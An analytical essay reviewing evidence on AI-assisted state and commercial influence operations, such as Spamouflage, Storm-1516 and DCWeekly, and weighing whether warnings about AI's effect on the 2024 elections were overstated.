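*Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a profit motive and a real audience. Tani traced a network of YouTube channels, with over 45 million views and 90,000 comments, to a company called Virelox. Actors read scripts that appeared to be at least partly written by language models, and most of the scripts attacked Democratic politicians. One casting call offered $26 a video. Researchers at Riddance AI, a firm that tracks AI-made content, thought the channels used human actors to avoid YouTube's AI labels and that most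 of the commenters were real. The company's internal figures for one channel showed a mostly American audience, 80% of it over 55. Virelox's founder denied working for campaigns or paid clients and said the company did not use AI-generated newsreaders.

NewsGuard thought financial gain was the likely aim of a TikTok network that put AI-made audio over real footage to invent British government rules. Some of the videos got more than 500,000 views. *Fake Avatars Flooding Social Media* (Media Confidential, 2026) reports that the New York Times also counted at least 304 AI-generated pro-Trump influencers on TikTok, whose purpose is less obvious. Trump reposted content from at least one of these accounts. If an influence operation ran that account, the repost alone would put the operation in category 5 of Nimmo's Breakout Scale.

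### Spamouflage before the 2026 midterms

Spamouflage changed much less. Graphika's *The #Americans* (2026), a sequel billed as "Season 2", came out in October, days before the midterm elections. It described three sets of pro-China activity on X. The accounts again questioned the integrity of US elections and posted from both ends of the political spectrum, and they again got most of their engagement from other accounts in the same network. One account used an AI-generated video to criticise the democratic process, but AI was otherwise not prominent in Graphika's findings.

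All three sets contained full-width punctuation, which people tend to produce when they type English on a Chinese-language keyboard. A language model writing in English would rarely produce it, so people probably typed at least some of the posts. Four years after ChatGPT came out, one of the world's largest influence operations was apparently still not using AI consistently to write text, the task AI does best.

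The operators did look for an audience elsewhere, and each set relied on accounts with an earlier history. The largest, with more than 200,000 followers, had been a blog about Philippine culture and was dormant from 2022 to 2024. ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) reported that Graphika could not tell whether someone had hijacked the account or its owner had sold it. SpeedySMM, a smaller account with 13,700 followers, was the only exception to the closed loop and regularly drew some authentic engagement.

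Graphika thought that the big account gave Spamouflage a "built-in reach" that most of its personas lack. The operators were apparently willing to buy or steal an audience, which supports Stubbs's view that distribution is the hard part. But people who followed a blog about Philippine culture may not have been interested in arguments about American elections. The sitcom fans on Spamouflage's old YouTube channel had mostly ignored its first video about Hong Kong.

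Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who has tracked Spamouflage, told the Associated Press in a story published by ABC News that there was "no chance it tips the balance in any real political conversation". He said it had been more effective at suppressing information, because its accounts often attack and harass members of the Chinese diaspora. Harassment can silence people without reaching a wider audience.

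## Was the danger of AI to the 2024 elections overstated?

Stubbs is not known to have said whether the danger of AI to the 2024 elections as a whole was overstated. But his view that AI propaganda mostly fails to find an audience is close to that of the researchers and companies who concluded after the elections that the warnings had been exaggerated. Their critics mostly object to how they measured the harm.

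### The warnings

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) collects some of the predictions from 2023 and early 2024, including a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, called deepfakes of politicians "an atomic bomb", according to Jordi Calvet-Bademunt of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank. The paper also cites surveys in which 84% of people across eight countries were concerned about AI being used to create fake content, and 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

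People feared different things. Some expected more misinformation, or more convincing misinformation, and Stubbs's claim about audiences bears mainly on these fears. Others worried that chatbots would give voters wrong information about an election, which involves no influence operation. Others thought that people would stop believing genuine recordings, a fear Stubbs shared when he warned of "zero trust" on PBS. Some of these warnings could still be right even if he is right about audiences.

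Some AI fakes did reach voters. Calvet-Bademunt notes that up to 20,000 people in New Hampshire received robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting, and that Donald Trump circulated an AI-generated picture of Taylor Swift endorsing him. Neither fake reached its audience through AI, since robocalls go directly to people's phones and Trump already had millions of followers. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found no significant evidence that AI had altered the results of the elections it examined, including those in the UK and France. That rules out a large effect, though an effect of a few hundred votes would be nearly impossible to detect.

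### What the AI companies reported

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) covers five operations that the company had disrupted in three months: two from Russia, one from Iran, one by the Israeli firm STOIC, and Spamouflage. The operators used OpenAI's models to write comments and articles, invent biographies for personas, translate text and fix code. OpenAI concluded that the operators produced more text, with fewer language errors, than their staff could have managed alone. Some also used the models to write replies to their own posts, to make the posts look popular.

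None of the five scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale. According to Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations*, some of the few real users who responded did so to call the posts fake. Nimmo, who led the investigation, said the operators still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it". Stubbs had been saying nearly the same thing, but both men had worked at Graphika, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

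OpenAI was in a good position to judge cost and volume, because it could see what the operators asked its models to do. It was less able to judge audiences, because it does not run the platforms where the posts appeared and, as it acknowledged, does not always know how people distribute what its products generate. Its conclusion was also narrower than the headlines suggested, saying only that the operations had not meaningfully increased their audience "as a result of our services". Even that would be hard to establish without knowing how large an audience they would have reached without those services.

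Nimmo warned against complacency, saying that operations which fail for years can suddenly reach a wide audience. Less than two months later Spamouflage had its TikTok hit, though apparently with little help from AI.

Other companies reached similar conclusions by the end of the year. According to Graphika, Meta judged that the risks "did not materialize in a significant way" and that AI's impact was "modest and limited in scope". Meta's image generator had rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of US politicians, including election deepfakes. ChatGPT had rejected over 250,000 such requests in the month before the US election. Anthropic reported that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of its models' use, and just over 1% in the final weeks.

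These figures are weak evidence about influence operations. Many of the rejected requests were presumably jokes, and a propagandist turned away by one company could have gone to another. Anthropic's percentage is even less informative, since a campaign could write thousands of posts without noticeably changing a popular chatbot's total traffic.

### Why voters are hard to reach and persuade

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who do not work for an AI company, reviewed the 78 cases in WIRED's AI Elections Project, a collection of known uses of AI in elections around the world. They found that half involved no intent to deceive, and that the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI. This supports Stubbs's doubts about impact but slightly weakens his claim about cost. If ordinary editing software can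 produce the same fake cheaply, AI saves little money on each one, and the saving matters mostly to people who want thousands of them, like the operators of the 91 TikTok accounts.

Simon and Altay argue that extra AI-made misinformation affects an election only if it outweighs whatever AI does for reliable sources, reaches people, and persuades them. They grant the first condition for the sake of argument and call the second "the main bottleneck", because voters already see more political messages than they can take in. They also think the internet already had plenty of false stories for anyone who wanted them, so a larger supply should not raise consumption much.

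Their evidence on persuasion comes from ordinary campaigning. One analysis of 40 field experiments, which test campaign methods on real voters, estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. A separate experiment showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. If professional campaigns achieve so little with that much exposure, Spamouflage is unlikely to achieve more with a few hundred views.

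Stubbs told Bloomberg that pro-Chinese operations can flood the information space even with poor material. Simon and Altay find the flooding argument unconvincing, because most people get their news from a few trusted sources, which have reputations to protect.

The TikTok investigation counts against this part of their case, because the algorithm showed false stories to accounts that had not searched for them. Still, some of the hundred million views may have replaced views of other partisan clips. If so, the extra harm was smaller than one might infer from the total.

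### Nine operations in *Cheap Tricks*

Dina Sadek and Margot Fulde-Hardy wrote *Cheap Tricks* for Graphika in November 2025, when Stubbs was already at OpenAI. They compared nine influence operations that used AI with the specialists' forecast of January 2023. They concluded that operations had become faster and larger, as predicted, but that expectations of greater sophistication were "largely overstated".

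CopyCop, a Russian network that set up more than 200 fake news and political websites in 2025, sometimes left its instructions to the AI in the published articles. A network very probably based in China, which Graphika calls Falsos Amigos, used AI to summarise articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN and hide their origin, but some of its thumbnail images still showed the CGTN logo. Sneer Review, another operation probably from China, used ChatGPT to write both posts and comments, but the only engagement came from its own accounts.

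Shadow Play is the hardest of the nine to reconcile with the conclusion, because its channels had 120 million YouTube views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy nevertheless say it failed to gain organic engagement, because some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts.

That is good evidence that few people cared enough to respond, but weaker evidence that few watched. The operators may have bought the views, or real people may have watched without responding. The 91 TikTok accounts drew plenty of likes and comments, so a popular video with almost none is suspicious. Only YouTube could settle the matter, for example by checking how long viewers stayed and whether their accounts behaved like real ones. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found the same pattern on channels that used imitations of celebrities' voices to praise India, where views rose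 without likes or comments. In both cases they treat low engagement as a sign of low reach, although the videos may have reached many people who didn't respond.

### Operations that nobody caught

These nine were all operations that investigators had found. If AI makes the better operations harder to detect, as the forecasters of 2023 expected, the nine are a biased sample. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that there are 100 operations, of which 20 are skilled and reach real people. If investigators catch 80% of the clumsy ones and 20% of the skilled ones, they will find 64 failures and 4 successes, and will report that about 6% of operations succeed when the true figure is 20%.

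The best reply is that successful operations are hard to hide, because a false story that millions of people repeat will attract journalists and fact-checkers even if its creators make no mistakes. This does not apply to operations that never seek a wide audience. OpenAI can also catch some operations whose public posts look convincing by detecting how they use its models. It cannot catch operations this way if they run a downloadable model on their own computers.

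Some operators may be more capable. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe a system that profiles users and tailors messages to them at scale, but Graphika had seen no compelling evidence of such a campaign. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* describes pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X that behave more like humans and use AI for pictures and translation instead of flooding the site. The company used its own detection method on data from 2024 to 2026. Its findings conflict with Graphika's on quality, but more humanlike accounts do not necessarily have more readers.

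### Companies with something to sell

Linvill, the Clemson researcher, said that Nimmo had incentives to play down AI's impact. The objection also applies to Meta and Anthropic, which, like Nimmo's employer, sell or promote AI models and would prefer not to be blamed for spoiling an election.

The companies' interest in the question is a fair reason to discount their conclusions, but others without that interest agreed with them. Jacob Shapiro, a Princeton political scientist, said in a talk summarised in CREST's *Disinformation* (2025) that people often overstate the impact of online influence campaigns, and that there was little evidence of language models amplifying propaganda. Linvill himself saw no chance of Spamouflage tipping a real political debate. The objection does not apply to Stubbs's remarks, because he was at Graphika when he made them, but it would apply to anything he said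 on the subject now.

OpenAI can also benefit from drawing attention to influence operations. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), it described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China. E&E News' *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* said the findings were likely to help those who blame foreigners for opposition to the AI data centres that OpenAI needs. OpenAI could have gained by exaggerating the campaigns' effect, but Nimmo said the company had seen no evidence that they had widely influenced public opinion.

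### A Russian site before and after AI

Linvill and his colleagues have also produced the best evidence that AI helps a real operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DCWeekly, a Russian-backed site that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 the site copied articles almost word for word, largely from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. On 20 September it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because one of that day's articles included a notice that GPT-3 had generated it.

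They collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period beforehand. They used that period as the baseline because output had slumped in the two months before the switch, and a comparison with the slump would have exaggerated the AI's effect. They could not rule out another change at the same time, such as a larger staff. But the old method was copying and pasting, which already takes about as little effort as any way of producing articles, so an increase of this size is good support for Stubbs's claim about volume.

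The operators also used the model to choose stories by scoring their importance, and to slant neutral reporting. According to one leaked note, an article favoured Republicans and Trump, as instructed. Slanting the reporting let the site draw on mainstream outlets as well as partisan ones that already had the right tone.

To test persuasion, Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after it. Participants rated their agreement with each article's main claim from 1 to 5. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants found the site equally credible in both periods.

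So the extra volume brought no clear loss of quality, which counts against a general claim that AI propaganda is slop. But the researchers recruited the readers, as in the earlier GPT-3 experiment. Wack and colleagues think the AI-written articles served mainly to make the site look like a working newspaper, so that it could host a few invented stories. Tens of thousands of social media users and members of the US Congress repeated one of these stories, about Ukraine's president Volodymyr Zelensky buying yachts.

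### Changing the subject of conversation

The BBC report that exposed DCWeekly in December 2023 also drew public attention to the wider campaign, which Microsoft later named Storm-1516. Between July 2023 and December 2024, the campaign released 11 false stories about luxury purchases by Zelensky or his wife. Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), in *State-sponsored agenda setting*, measured whether people talked about these stories and looked them up, but not whether anyone believed them.

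The stories were convenient to study because they contained unusual words. Almost nobody mentioned Zelensky and Bugatti together until the campaign claimed that he had bought one. For each story the researchers compared the four weeks before its release with the week of release and the four weeks after, using the model

*y*(*i*, *t*) = *a*(*i*) + *B*(*t*) + error.

Here *y*(*i*, *t*) is the share of posts or searches about the Zelenskys that concerned story *i* in week *t*, *a*(*i*) is that story's normal level before release, and *B*(*t*) is the average change across all 11 stories. They ran the same model on the share of posts that implied any kind of corruption, which they estimated by having a language model classify 40,000 sampled posts.

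| Share of posts or searches about the Zelenskys | Before release | Change in week of release | Change one week later | Change two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X posts with the story's keywords | 0.0% | +7.6 points | +0.9 | *+1.6* |
| X posts implying corruption | 10.2% | +6.8 points | *−0.6* | *−0.6* |
| Google searches with the story's keywords | 0.1% | +5.3 points | +2.5 | +0.8 |

The changes in italics are not statistically significant. X had about 75,000 posts a day that mentioned the couple, so 7.6% of an average week would be around 40,000 posts. The rise in talk of corruption matters most, because it means the stories did not simply replace other accusations. The rise was brief, but the campaign kept releasing new stories. In Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Linvill argues that such a rise can be enough to have an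 effect, since politicians may respond to what their supporters seem to be talking about.

The method assumes that nothing else pushed the conversation the same way during those weeks. If the campaign timed its stories for moments when Ukraine's finances were already in the news, the estimates are too high. Fake accounts could also have inflated the number of posts. But removing the accounts with the fewest followers did not weaken the results, and the rise in Google searches suggests that real people were curious.

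This is a serious problem for anyone who judges an operation by engagement with its own posts, because a person who hears about the Bugatti and complains about it in their own words adds nothing to the operation's likes or shares. The same gap appears in *Cheap Tricks*, where Graphika notes that CopyCop's posts got minimal engagement but that VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, credited the operation with very high visibility.

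It is less of a problem for Stubbs's view of AI, because Warren and colleagues do not measure how much AI contributed to the stories. VIGINUM, which examined 77 of the campaign's operations up to March 2025, found deepfakes but also videos with amateur actors. Paid influencers with large followings did most of the spreading. The campaign used AI to make some of the material and fill the fake newspapers, but it seems to have paid to reach its audience, much as House of News did with advertisements.

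AI's share has probably grown since. According to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*, Microsoft counted more than 1,000 artificially generated videos for the campaign in the first quarter of 2026. Warren and colleagues counted about one false story a week in 2023 and 2024. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that JD Vance, the US vice-president, repeated one of the campaign's stories. Nobody has yet repeated the Clemson study for this later period, so it is unknown whether the additional videos drew more attention.

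### The dispute since 2024

Few people now defend the most dramatic predictions about 2024. The debate is now about whether that year is a guide to later ones. In *Countdown to the Midterms*, Linzer and Harper (2025) accept that AI did not cause the widespread catastrophe some had feared, but warn against mistaking this for stability.

OpenAI's ratings give some support to that warning. In August 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation that used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. The institute listed real scholars who had never heard of it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that OpenAI put the operation at the low end of category 3, with modest reach. The cases rated 4 and 5 followed in October. Companies choose which cases to publish, so these don't establish a trend,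 but a company trying to hide harm would be unlikely to publish them.

Investigators may also be seeing less than they used to. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta argues that political attacks on this research have damaged the collective ability to understand foreign influence. DiResta was writing after X removed a network of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, the platform's first public takedown in years. Only 200 of those accounts posted about American AI and energy policy, the subject that made the news. If X published no takedowns during the 2024 campaign, the reassuring reviews of that year lacked evidence from the platform where Spamouflage's fake voters mostly posted.

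In an essay summarised in Boston Global Forum's *When Virality Is The Message* (2026), DiResta also argues that AI propaganda is often meant to spread rather than to persuade, and that people share it because it is funny or shocking.

Stubbs's own known remarks since he joined OpenAI are about scams, so it is unclear whether he still thinks that AI propaganda mostly fails. His last known comments on the question were in autumn 2024, before either Clemson study was published and two years before OpenAI gave an operation a 5.
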